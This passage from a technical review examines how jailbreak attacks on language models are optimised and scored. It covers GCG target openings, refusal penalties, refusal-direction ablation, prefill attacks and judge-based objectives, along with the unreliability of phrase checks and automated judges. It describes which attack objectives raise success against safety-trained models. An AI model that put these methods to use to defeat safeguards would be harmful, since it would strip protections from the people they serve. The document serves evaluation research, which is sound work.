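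Supplying the opening only approximates a perfect search, because $P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$ also depends on the prompt. Text found by a search can raise this probability, even though the objective doesn't reward it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG suffixes (text placed after the request) on Gemma 2 2B. Most of them made the model more likely to comply after a supplied opening than random suffixes did. A test that supplies the opening after the bare request could therefore underestimate the effect of a successful attack. But the low-loss attacks in the labelled data included text found by a search, and they mostly failed too.

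The direct evidence that the objective is overconstrained is weaker. Llama 3 seldom starts an answer with "Sure", so Zhu and colleagues dropped that word from the target and ran GCG again. The loss fell consistently. They report in the text that success also rose, but in the results caption that it stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Judges that hid the problem

The hand labels were also used to check three automated judges, from the benchmarks HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. On Llama 2, each judge agreed with the human labels at least 93% of the time. On Gemma 2, agreement fell to between 76% and 82.5%, and the worst judge put the success rate at nearly 40% when it was actually about 10%. The judges never counted a direct refusal as a success, so their false positives were incomplete and unrealistic answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers had built these judges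 using output from older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

StrongREJECT's judge was the most accurate of the three, with 89.3% agreement overall, but the researchers had chosen its cut-off to fit these same answers. Their own judge, a larger model whose instructions stress completeness and realism, reached 91.8%.

The false alarms occur on exactly the answers that a misspecified objective produces. When GCG optimized the whole prompt for Llama 3, the success rate with the usual opening was 14% under the new judge and 38% under JailbreakBench's. An evaluator using JailbreakBench's judge would have had much less reason to suspect that the objective was misspecified.

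### Changing the target and keeping the search

Zhu and colleagues next replaced the usual opening with openings tailored to the model and the request, and left GCG otherwise unchanged. The abstract reports a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, and the introduction also gives a rise from 16% to 70%, which comes from a different threat model.

| What the attacker could write | Usual opening | Tailored openings |
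|---|---|---|
| A short suffix after the request | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| A suffix twice as long | 16.4% | 70.0% |
| The whole prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% |

The 80% and 16% success rates aren't directly comparable, because the attacker had more freedom in one case. The extra freedom raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with the new openings but barely changed it with the usual one. An evaluator who gave the attacker more freedom but kept the usual opening would have seen the rate stay near 15%, and might have mistaken that for the model's worst case.

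Most of the gain in the last row came from a drop in incomplete answers, from 35.5% to 2.3%. Off-topic or unrealistic answers also fell, from 34.2% to 17.8%. The usual opening had already reduced refusals to 16.2%, so the first fault probably mattered more than the second here.

Changing the target had the largest effect on Llama 3. When the search could change the whole prompt, a different target raised success from 42% to 73% on Llama 2, from 7% to 51% on Gemma 2, and only from 47% to 59% on Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, the usual opening succeeded 16.5% of the time with the longer suffix and 47% when the search could change the whole prompt. Changing the target while keeping the longer suffix helped more, raising success to as much as 61%. A second search method showed a similar pattern, with success rising from 5% to 78% on Llama 3 and from 51% to 60% on Llama 3.1.

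The judge that scored the attacks had also helped choose the new openings, so the selection could have favoured answers that this judge wrongly accepts. The gains also appeared with the other three judges on all four models, though their estimates for Llama 3 ranged from 44 to 70 points. Zhu and colleagues also had a model compare the answers with those of an uncensored model. The attacked models' answers won about 10% of the comparisons with the usual opening and 30% to 50% with the new ones. The researchers note that no answer contained materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet.

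### Later tests

The usual target opening has also failed on larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers used GCG to find a single suffix for many harmful requests. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, began by agreeing to the request but then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness. Their average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

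The opening may be an even poorer guide for models that don't write from left to right. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) tested LLaDA, which fills in an answer's tokens over several passes. The loss was often a poor match for the text LLaDA produced. In the most successful version of the attack, the share of runs that found a working prompt at any stage was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end, so the attack had discarded some working prompts.

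A low GCG success rate on a recent model is therefore hard to interpret. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests on a small Qwen2.5 model but only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as judged by GPT-4o. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used targets that changed during the search and reached a 100% success rate on 40 models, including GPT-OSS-20B.

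The 100% partly reflects the rules of the test. Xiu and colleagues set no limit on the number of rounds, so an attack could continue until a scoring model accepted an answer, and each round gave the scorer another chance to accept one wrongly. GPT-OSS-20B took 65 rounds on average, the most of any model, compared with about two for Llama 3 8B. The scorer also used the same five criteria to choose targets and to decide success. With a fixed budget, the new attack still averaged 98.8% on four models, but it changed the search as well as the target, so the result doesn't show how much the target contributed.

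The fixed-budget test by Xiu and colleagues also casts doubt on the size of the AdvPrefix gain. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 42% of the time with the usual opening and 25% with AdvPrefix's openings. Over all four models, the averages were 27.5% with the usual opening and 29.0% with AdvPrefix's. (The paper prints 25.5% for the usual opening, which doesn't match its own entries.) Xiu and colleagues were testing a rival method, used a different judge, and allowed less than a third of the search steps that Zhu and colleagues had used. The gain may need a long search, but it shrank so much under another group's conditions that it shouldn't be treated as constant. Geisler and colleagues found AdvPrefix's targets weaker than their own judge-based objective on Llama 3 8B, and more clearly so on a defended version of that model.

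Comparisons across papers are even weaker. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B range from 23.7% to 88% on requests from the same benchmark.

The broadest recent evidence comes from supplied openings, which need no search. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 recent open models. They wrote five variants of each kind for every request and counted a success if at least one variant led to an answer that two judges both rated as detailed and harmful. On average across six large models, a general statement of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 73.7%.

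These differences come from the opening alone, so they show directly how much $P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$ depends on $o$. Tailoring the opening to the model helped here too. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, one of the more resistant models, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general kind.

Supplying the opening requires control over the model's output. Anyone running an open model has that control, but a chatbot's user usually doesn't, so the figures don't estimate the worst behaviour that someone who can only write prompts could elicit. Counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works also raises the figures. Even with no supplied opening, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests when Struppek and colleagues made each request 115 times.

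### Did developers train against the popular opening?

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the newer models' behaviour. Safety-trained models almost never produce harmful answers on their own, so developers who want to teach them to recover from a bad start have to write those starts themselves. They might well use the standard attack opening. A model could then learn to stop or change the subject after that opening but remain vulnerable to others, and its measured robustness would rise much more than its real robustness. The published version, *AdvPrefix* (2025), states this more firmly than the first version, saying that safety alignment "fails to generalize to new prefixes".

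This explanation relies on a guess about the training data, and some of the results fit it poorly. The new openings also raised attack success on Llama 2 by 30 points, although that model came out in the same month as GCG, too early for its developers to have trained against the attack. When the attacker could write the whole prompt, the gain was far smaller on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 3, even though Llama 3.1 is newer. Removing "Sure" from the target made the opening less familiar to Llama 3 but improved success slightly at best. However, a model trained on one phrase might also resist a close variant.

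The comparison is also between one fixed opening and openings that the researchers chose because they worked. The chosen openings should do better even on a model whose developers had never heard of "Sure, here is". Struppek and colleagues' results suggest a simpler cause, which is that an opening that names the request, unlike a general one, commits the model to the topic.

There is also evidence that training on bad starts can generalise. Qi and colleagues' deeper training reduced the success of attacks that were not part of the training. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), researchers trained models to recover from flawed reasoning supplied to them. The models became safer when the flawed reasoning came from other sources, and eventually also on ordinary prompts with no reasoning supplied.

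A direct test would give two copies of a model the same safety training, except that one copy would also be trained to refuse after the popular opening. Researchers would then attack both copies with that opening and with a fixed set of others, none chosen for success on either copy. If the extra training lowered success only for the popular opening, the suspicion would be right. Robey and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in their classifier trained on single-step attacks. If success fell about equally for all the openings, the extra training would have made the model safer, and something else would have to explain Llama 3's 14%.

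## What does the probability of refusal measure?

An attacker can also search for prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse. Researchers use refusals to judge whether an attack succeeded too, usually by counting an answer as harmful if it contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The attack objective and the success criterion are separate choices, so an attacker can minimise refusals and have a judge score the answers, or optimise for an affirmative prefix and score the answers with a phrase check.

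If refusals do no harm, the probability of harm is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(\text{no refusal}\mid x)\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\text{no refusal}).$$

A refusal objective includes only the first factor, the probability of no refusal. Because the second factor cannot exceed 1, this probability is an upper bound on the harm from that prompt, whereas the probability of one harmful string is a lower bound. The upper bound can be just as loose, as it was for prompt B in the earlier example.

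### Adding a penalty for refusals

*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2024) argues that refusals are easier to target than harmful answers because refusals vary less in wording. Its attack keeps the affirmative prefix and also penalises refusal phrases anywhere in the answer.

To penalise refusals, Zhou and colleagues use $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of a token in a refusal phrase. This is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5 and only 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01, so the attacker gains almost nothing by making rare refusals rarer. If the attacker instead minimised the logarithm of a refusal's probability, the score could improve without limit. Cutting that probability from one in a million to one in a billion would improve the score by 6.9, even though the model already almost never refused.

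The researchers compared this objective with GCG's usual one on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with GCG. Both objectives used the same search, and the new one took less than 1% longer on the model they timed. They scored the answers with a phrase check and HarmBench's classifier.

| Model | Phrase check, usual objective | Phrase check, with penalty | HarmBench, usual objective | HarmBench, with penalty |
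|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 38% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 69% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2 7B | 45% | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 78% | 56% | 71% |

The new objective raised HarmBench's success rate by 12 points on average, but the penalty may not account for the whole gain, because the attack also gives more weight to the first tokens of the target opening. An unweighted average over the opening can look good even when the first token is still unlikely, and in that case the model never starts the opening.

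The choice of criterion can hide an improvement. With Llama 3.1 and a different set of requests, the phrase check gave 77% for both objectives, but HarmBench's figure rose from 32% to 47%.

### Contrasting a harmful answer with a harmless one

ReMiss, an attack by Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, compares two fixed answers. The harmless one, $y^+$, is what the model writes in reply to the bare request, which is usually a refusal. The harmful one, $y^-$, is the benchmark's target text, which in AdvBench is an affirmative prefix. The attack minimises

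$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model under attack and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, here the base version of Llama 2. A negative $\Delta$ means that, compared with the reference, the attacked model favours the harmful text more than the harmless one.

The reference model stops the search from taking a shortcut. Gibberish might make a particular refusal a thousand times less likely in both models, and the first term would then stay the same. When the researchers left the reference out, success on Llama 2 7B fell to zero even with ten attempts per request, compared with 10.6% for the full method. They attribute the drop to the search making the harmless answer ever less likely, which is the problem that Zhou and colleagues' penalty avoids. (ReMiss gives the attacked model's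 probabilities extra weight, so the cancellation is only partial.)

The closest comparison is with AdvPrompter, an attack that uses a similar training procedure but optimises for the target text alone. With one attempt on each unseen request, ReMiss raised the success rate from 19.5% to 48.1% on Vicuna 13B, from 54.3% to 88.5% on Mistral 7B, and from 1.0% to 4.8% on Llama 2 7B. On Vicuna 7B, however, AutoDAN succeeded on 63.2% of requests and ReMiss on 49.0%.

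Those figures come from a phrase check, as does the evidence that $\Delta$ is a better guide than the probability of the target text. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, ranking by $\Delta$ would place the success higher 97% of the time, compared with 82% for ranking by the target text's probability. But "success" here meant the absence of refusal phrases, and $\Delta$ largely contrasts a refusal with a compliant opening, so the result shows that $\Delta$ predicts refusals well but not that it predicts harm. Two model-based judges also rated ReMiss above AdvPrompter, so its advantage isn't only a product of the phrase check.

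### The internal direction linked to refusal

A third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded this activity in 13 open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in the space of possible activity. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed at every layer and token, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one asking Gemma 7B to list the benefits of yoga.

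On HarmBench, the researchers compared removing the direction with GCG.

| Model | Direction removed | GCG, one suffix for many requests | GCG, separate suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because removing the direction is also a single change that applies to every request. The low figures for Llama 2 depend heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Without the system prompt, removing the direction succeeded 79.9% of the time on the 7B model and 62.9% on the 70B model.

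This method edits the model rather than the prompt, so its success rate is not a lower bound on $W$ when the attacker can only write prompts.

Removing one direction can also miss much of the behaviour that appears when a model stops refusing. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) removed between two and seven directions, using the best number for each model. Success on Llama 3 8B was 88%, compared with 15% for a single direction and 2% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 59%, 0% and 33%. Arditi and colleagues measured 22.6% for a single direction on Llama 2 7B with the same benchmark, so the single-direction estimate depends on details of the procedure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety rules and on a model's limited abilities.

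Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, introduced IRIS, an attack whose objective rewards prompts that produce little activity along the refusal direction. The objective also rewards prompts that make a target text more likely. The target is what the model writes when the refusal direction is removed. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 2% of 50 requests with its usual objective and 58% with the IRIS objective. IRIS still reached about 50% with the stock opening as its target, so the refusal term accounts for most of the gain.

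The 2% was too low even for an attack with the usual objective. When the researchers tried all 50 GCG suffixes on every request and kept the best one for each, success rose from 2% to 18% on Llama 3 and from 34% to 88% on Llama 2. A suffix optimised for one request often worked better on another request than the suffix optimised for that request. Huang and colleagues see this as proof that the search was far from optimal. However, a perfect search could produce the same pattern, because the suffix that makes the target opening most likely may not be the one that leads to the most harm.

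They scored IRIS with a judge, so its gain doesn't come only from the absence of refusal phrases. They also warn that IRIS sometimes produced harmful answers in other languages or in code, which the judge missed. The judge made this error two to three times more often with IRIS than with older attacks.

An internal signal can also make the search faster without making the attack much stronger. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) replaced AutoDAN's usual objective with a small classifier trained to predict refusal from a model's internal activity. On two small models, the modified attack succeeded at least as often as the original in about half the search time.

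Lowering the refusal signal doesn't necessarily change how a model represents the request. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remains.

### Answers without a refusal that do no harm

Of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the translation attack ranked first by the phrase check, which it nearly always passed, and last by a stricter evaluator, which it almost never satisfied. This is an extreme case, but the phrase check overstates the success of most attacks. The average success rate across all eight was 68.3% by the phrase check and 26.8% by the evaluator.

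Human labels also show that answers that aren't refusals often aren't successful jailbreaks. One dataset that Mu used contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, all chosen because they were not refusals. People labelled only 73 of them, or 22%, as successful jailbreaks. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), attacks fail mainly because the answer is unhelpful, and the jailbreak itself often causes this by introducing irrelevant material.

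A phrase check can even rank attacks in the wrong order. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared such a check with human ratings of 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreak methods. The check's scores were too high by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the 17 methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. The strangest prompts may then get the fewest refusals and the worst answers.

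### Answers that contain a refusal and still do harm

A phrase check can also miss harmful answers. If a model apologises, says it can't help and then gives full instructions, a check that searches the whole answer for refusal phrases counts it as a refusal. The same happens when the model gives the instructions first and then warns that the act is illegal. Some requests contain a word from the check's list, so an answer that repeats the request is counted as a refusal however harmful it is.

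Checking only the beginning of the answer doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues note that a check of the first 32 tokens can miss a later refusal, while one that covers 512 tokens can count a harmful answer as a refusal because it ends with a disclaimer. Their phrase check agreed with human labels 74% of the time, compared with 80% for both GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier.

The phrase check can underestimate or overestimate an attack's success rate. With the usual objective, its success rate was less than half of HarmBench's on Llama 2 13B but 16 percentage points higher than HarmBench's on Llama 3.1. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a persuasion-based attack on Vicuna succeeded on 46 of 50 requests according to the phrase check and on all 50 according to the evaluator.

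Phrase checks remain common because they take almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a 30-phrase check as its main measure for about 215,000 answers, with a language model as a second judge. The researchers acknowledge that the check misclassifies answers that contain a refusal phrase but still comply with the request.

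These answers also invalidate the upper bound, because some responses counted as refusals are harmful. Similarly, an attacker who penalises refusal phrases can reject a very harmful prompt merely because the answers end with a warning.

### What changes during an attack?

A single success rate can't show whether an attack works by reducing refusals or by making the other answers more harmful. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects. The study mainly examines how repeated sampling affects attacks, but its data also show how the whole range of answers changes during a search.

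Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, PAIR and REINFORCE-GCG, Geisler and colleagues' judge-based method. They attacked Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3 8B defended with Circuit Breakers, and the Llama 2 7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from bad starts. For each of the first 100 HarmBench requests, they saved the prompt from every step of each search, sampled many answers to it and scored each answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's judge.

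The scores fell roughly into three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. As GCG searched for better prompts against Llama 3.1, refusals became less common, but the share of harmful answers among the other answers hardly changed. This held for every cut-off tested between 0.3 and 0.7.

They expected this from GCG, since its usual objective doesn't reward more harmful continuations. But REINFORCE-GCG, which optimises a judge's score, showed almost the same pattern. They first suspected a mismatch between judges, because the attack used HarmBench's and the evaluation used StrongREJECT's. Using StrongREJECT's judge for both gave similar results, and they don't settle on a cause.

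The pattern has exceptions. On the specially trained Llama 2, GCG made the remaining answers more harmful. PAIR barely changed the refusal rate or the harm of the remaining answers, and BEAST reduced refusals only on Llama 3.1. AutoDAN's search had little effect except on the Circuit Breakers model, partly because its handwritten starting prompts already worked well on Gemma and Llama 3.1.

The flat curves are also weaker evidence than they look. When two people checked 400 answers that the judge had scored at 0.5 or higher, they agreed that the answer was harmful in only 59% of cases from the standard attacks. In borderline cases, where the judge had flagged just one of many sampled answers, they agreed that it was harmful 54% of the time. So many false alarms could hide a real change in harm. The mix of answered requests may also change during a search. If the search gradually gets answers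 to harder requests, and those answers are less useful, the average could stay flat even while answers to the easier requests become more harmful.

### Which claims can a refusal rate support?

A refusal rate measures how willing a model is to engage with a request. If the share of harmful answers among non-refusals stays constant during an attack, as it nearly did for GCG on Llama 3.1, the refusal rate also tracks changes in harm. It is much less reliable for comparing different attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the phrase check counted 93 successes for the persuasion attack and the evaluator counted 79, but the evaluator rejected nearly all of the translation attack's apparent successes.

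Comparisons between models have the same problem. When Zhu and colleagues tested the usual opening, the attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 would look far more dangerous if judged by refusal rates alone.

A very high refusal rate puts a tighter limit on the probability of harm than a low one does. If a reliable check finds that a model fully refuses a given prompt 98% of the time, at most 2% of its answers to that prompt can be harmful. If the refusal rate is 10%, the probability of harm could be anywhere between 0% and 90%. Neither rate limits the probability of harm on prompts that the search never tried.

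## What changes when the attack maximises a judge's score?

An attacker can also have a judge read the model's answers during the search, and look for the prompt with the highest average score. Geisler and colleagues write this objective as

$$\max_{x\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,J(y)\,],$$

where $J(y)$ is the judge's score for the answer $y$, between 0 and 1. This is the definition of $W$ with the judge's score in place of the true harm. The attacker doesn't have to guess an opening or a wording, because every answer that the judge considers harmful counts, in proportion to its probability.

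If each answer's score is the probability that the answer is harmful, the objective is exactly the probability of harm:

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,J(y)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid y)=P(\text{harm}\mid x).$$

Geisler and colleagues call such a judge well calibrated. The term often means something weaker, for example that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 in some collection are harmful. Suppose the harmless 30% are all parodies. A search could find a prompt that makes the model write only parodies, which would score 0.7 but do no harm. The equation holds only if the judge's errors average out for every prompt the search might try, and a test on a fixed collection of answers can't establish that.

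If the judge's errors are small, a perfect search still finds a prompt nearly as harmful as the worst one. Suppose the judge's average score for every prompt is within $\beta$ of the true probability of harm. The search then returns a prompt whose true probability of harm is at least $W-2\beta$, because at worst the judge underrates the most harmful prompt by $\beta$ and overrates the chosen one by $\beta$. In the earlier example of four prompts, the attack chose C because the judge overrated C by 35 percentage points and D by 5.

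The affirmative-prefix objective is a special case of the same formula. It replaces the sampled answers with one fixed opening and scores it 1, whether or not the model would ever write that opening. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe it as a biased estimate of the judge-based objective.

### From scores to a better prompt

Nobody can score every possible answer, so the search has to work from a few. Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992. It relies on the identity

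$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[J(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,J(y)\,\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)\,].$$

The attacker doesn't need a gradient from the judge. It generates some answers, has the judge score them, then works out which changes to the prompt would make the high-scoring answers more likely. To reduce noise, it weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. Three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the search favours prompts that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

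At each step the attack uses up to four answers: the usual target opening followed by the model's own continuation, the greedy answer, one random sample, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. When Geisler and colleagues combine the objective with GCG, GCG proposes 512 token swaps as usual and keeps the one that most increases the weighted log-probability of these answers. The judge therefore never scores the model's responses to most of the candidates.

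The loss that Geisler and colleagues use differs noticeably from the ideal formula. They concede that it isn't strictly consistent, because it depends on a small, partly hand-picked set of answers that changes from step to step. The judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so in practice the attack raises the probability of answers that score near 1.

In tests on Llama 3 8B, adding a random sample to the target opening left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the best harmful answer found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. Most of the gain came from pursuing harmful answers that the model had already produced, and little came from sampling its behaviour more widely.

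### Gains with the same search

The main experiment used 200 requests from HarmBench, whose classifier appeared in earlier comparisons. Geisler and colleagues tested their objective with two searches, GCG and a version of PGD for text. The PGD version lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens during the search, then rounds the blend to a real token. Each search ran for the same number of steps with both objectives.

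| Model | GCG, target opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, target opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Llama 3 resisted 65% of attacks when GCG targeted the usual opening, but only 27% with the new objective.

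The attacks ran for the same number of steps, but a GCG step took about nine times as long on average with the judge, mainly because the search had to score longer answers. The extra computing time doesn't seem to explain the result, though. When Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG ten times as many steps on 50 of the requests, the judge-based attacks were still ahead on Llama 3 for most running times.

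GCG uses its objective both to suggest token swaps and to choose among them, and another test separated these two uses. When the researchers suggested swaps at random and used the judge-based objective only to choose among them, the attack still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. It also worked well when they used the old objective to suggest swaps and the judge-based one to choose.

A weakness of the GCG results, which the table doesn't show, is that the attack optimised the verdict of HarmBench's main judge, and the same judge determined whether the attack had succeeded. The judge's scores also helped determine which of the 500 prompts the attack returned. The final test used the greedy answer, which is the same every time, so the judge mostly scored an answer it had already marked as a success. The only difference was length, with up to 128 tokens scored during the search and up to 512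 in the final test. An answer wrongly marked as a success during the search would often have been marked as one again in the final test.

### A defence that garbles harmful answers

Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this defence as training a model to produce improbable, meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. A model that starts to comply may therefore switch to meaningless text before it says anything useful, so refusal is not the only safe outcome.

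The abstract reports that success with GCG rose from 2% to 50%. However, the 50% covers only requests for which an attack had already worked on the undefended model, and each attack started from the harmful answer that model had given. If these requests were the 73% in the table above, and the rest are counted as failures, the success rate was about 37% of all requests. Without those starting answers, it was 23% of all 200 requests.

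The researchers repeated the comparison with AdvPrefix's tailored openings as the starting point.

| Opening | Undefended, maximise opening | Undefended, maximise judge's score | Defended, maximise opening | Defended, maximise judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 35% | 73% | 2% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix | 70% | 81% | 14% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better opening achieved nearly as much as the judge did (70% against 73%). The judge mattered much more on the defended model, where it raised success by 34 percentage points even with a good opening. The 48% is a better headline figure than the 50% because it isn't marked as covering only a subset.

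A judge's verdict is also hardest to trust on defended models. Geisler and colleagues note that the model often begins to stutter late in its answers, and a judge may accept an answer that starts out harmful and then becomes incoherent.

### Changing the judge after the search

The PGD experiment is a partial check. To save memory, the search used a smaller HarmBench judge based on Mistral 7B, while the main judge, based on Llama 2 13B, scored the final answers. The success rate still rose on all five models, by 5 to 30 points.

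The smaller judge's published figures show how much of the apparent gain carried over. The table gives the increase in success, in percentage points, when PGD maximised the judge's score instead of targeting the usual opening.

| Model | Search judge, 128 tokens | Other judge, 128 tokens | Other judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | +30 | +12 | +26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | +41 | +23 | +30 |
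| Llama 2 7B | +6 | +5 | +5 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1 | −7 | +12 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | +13 | +10 | +7 |
| Average | +18 | +9 | +16 |

For answers of the same length, the gain was only about half as large by the other judge's scores, and on Llama 3 there was a loss. The search judge's success rates were on average 3 points higher than the other judge's when the objective was the usual opening, and 13 points higher after the attack had optimised against the search judge. The gap would be expected to widen in this way if some of the new successes were errors by the search judge.

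By 512 tokens, most of the gain also appeared in the other judge's scores. The benign explanation is that many answers hadn't reached their harmful part after 128 tokens, and the smaller judge predicted it earlier. But a longer answer also gives a judge more material to misread, so the recovery doesn't prove this explanation. Both judges come from the same benchmark and may make the same mistakes, so this is a weaker test than using an unrelated judge or a group of human readers.

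### How often are the judges right?

Two judges appear in much of this research. HarmBench's is a language model fine-tuned for the single task of giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer carries out a request. StrongREJECT's was developed because earlier evaluations counted empty answers as successes. According to *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), it follows a rubric and gives a continuous harm score instead of a verdict. Researchers who need a verdict usually choose a cut-off, often 0.5.

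Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's judge on 596 answers that three people had each labelled. The judge agreed with the majority label 90% of the time. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (precision). These figures imply that it also flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless answers, or 16%. The test was favourable to the judge because HarmBench's developers had assembled these answers to validate it.

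Gao also tested three small general-purpose models as judges. Their precision was 81% to 94%, but their recall was between 6% and 65%. Gao didn't tune the instructions, which may explain part of the low recall. A larger model can do better. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 answers, while a keyword check agreed on 62.

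The choice of judge can affect results more than the differences researchers are trying to measure. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model. One labelled 0.3% of them unsafe and the other 4.4%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two judges differed by about 30% for two of the attacked models. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, matched human labels 93% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 79% on Qwen3 8B's. Corrected for chance agreement, the two figures were 0.83 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

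### An audit of flagged answers

The March 2026 audit *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests. The researchers asked some of the requests directly and used four attacks for the others: GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. The labels run from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an answer labelled 3 or more counts as harmful. The researchers wrote 2,370 of the labels and hired people to write the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

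They then compared four judges with the labels, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Choosing a different cut-off didn't help. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama 3.1, another judge, JailJudge, ranked the harmful one higher 64% of the time when the attack was GCG and 48% when it was REINFORCE-GCG.

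These results can be consistent with Gao's 90%, because the two studies tested judges on different sets of answers. Labels are expensive, so the audit covered only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already scored above 0.5, which removed nearly all the easy cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals, and StrongREJECT's judge flags the other 100, half of them wrongly. A second judge that gives the same verdicts is right about 950 of the 1,000 answers but only 50 of the 100 that people labelled, so its measured accuracy in the audit would be 50%.

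The near-chance figures therefore show that the other judges were poor at sorting StrongREJECT's correct alarms from its false ones, but not how accurate they are overall. They also don't cover harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those. Poor sorting matters for success rates because both the true and the false successes come from the answers StrongREJECT flagged. In the example, a judge with 95% accuracy gives a success rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%.

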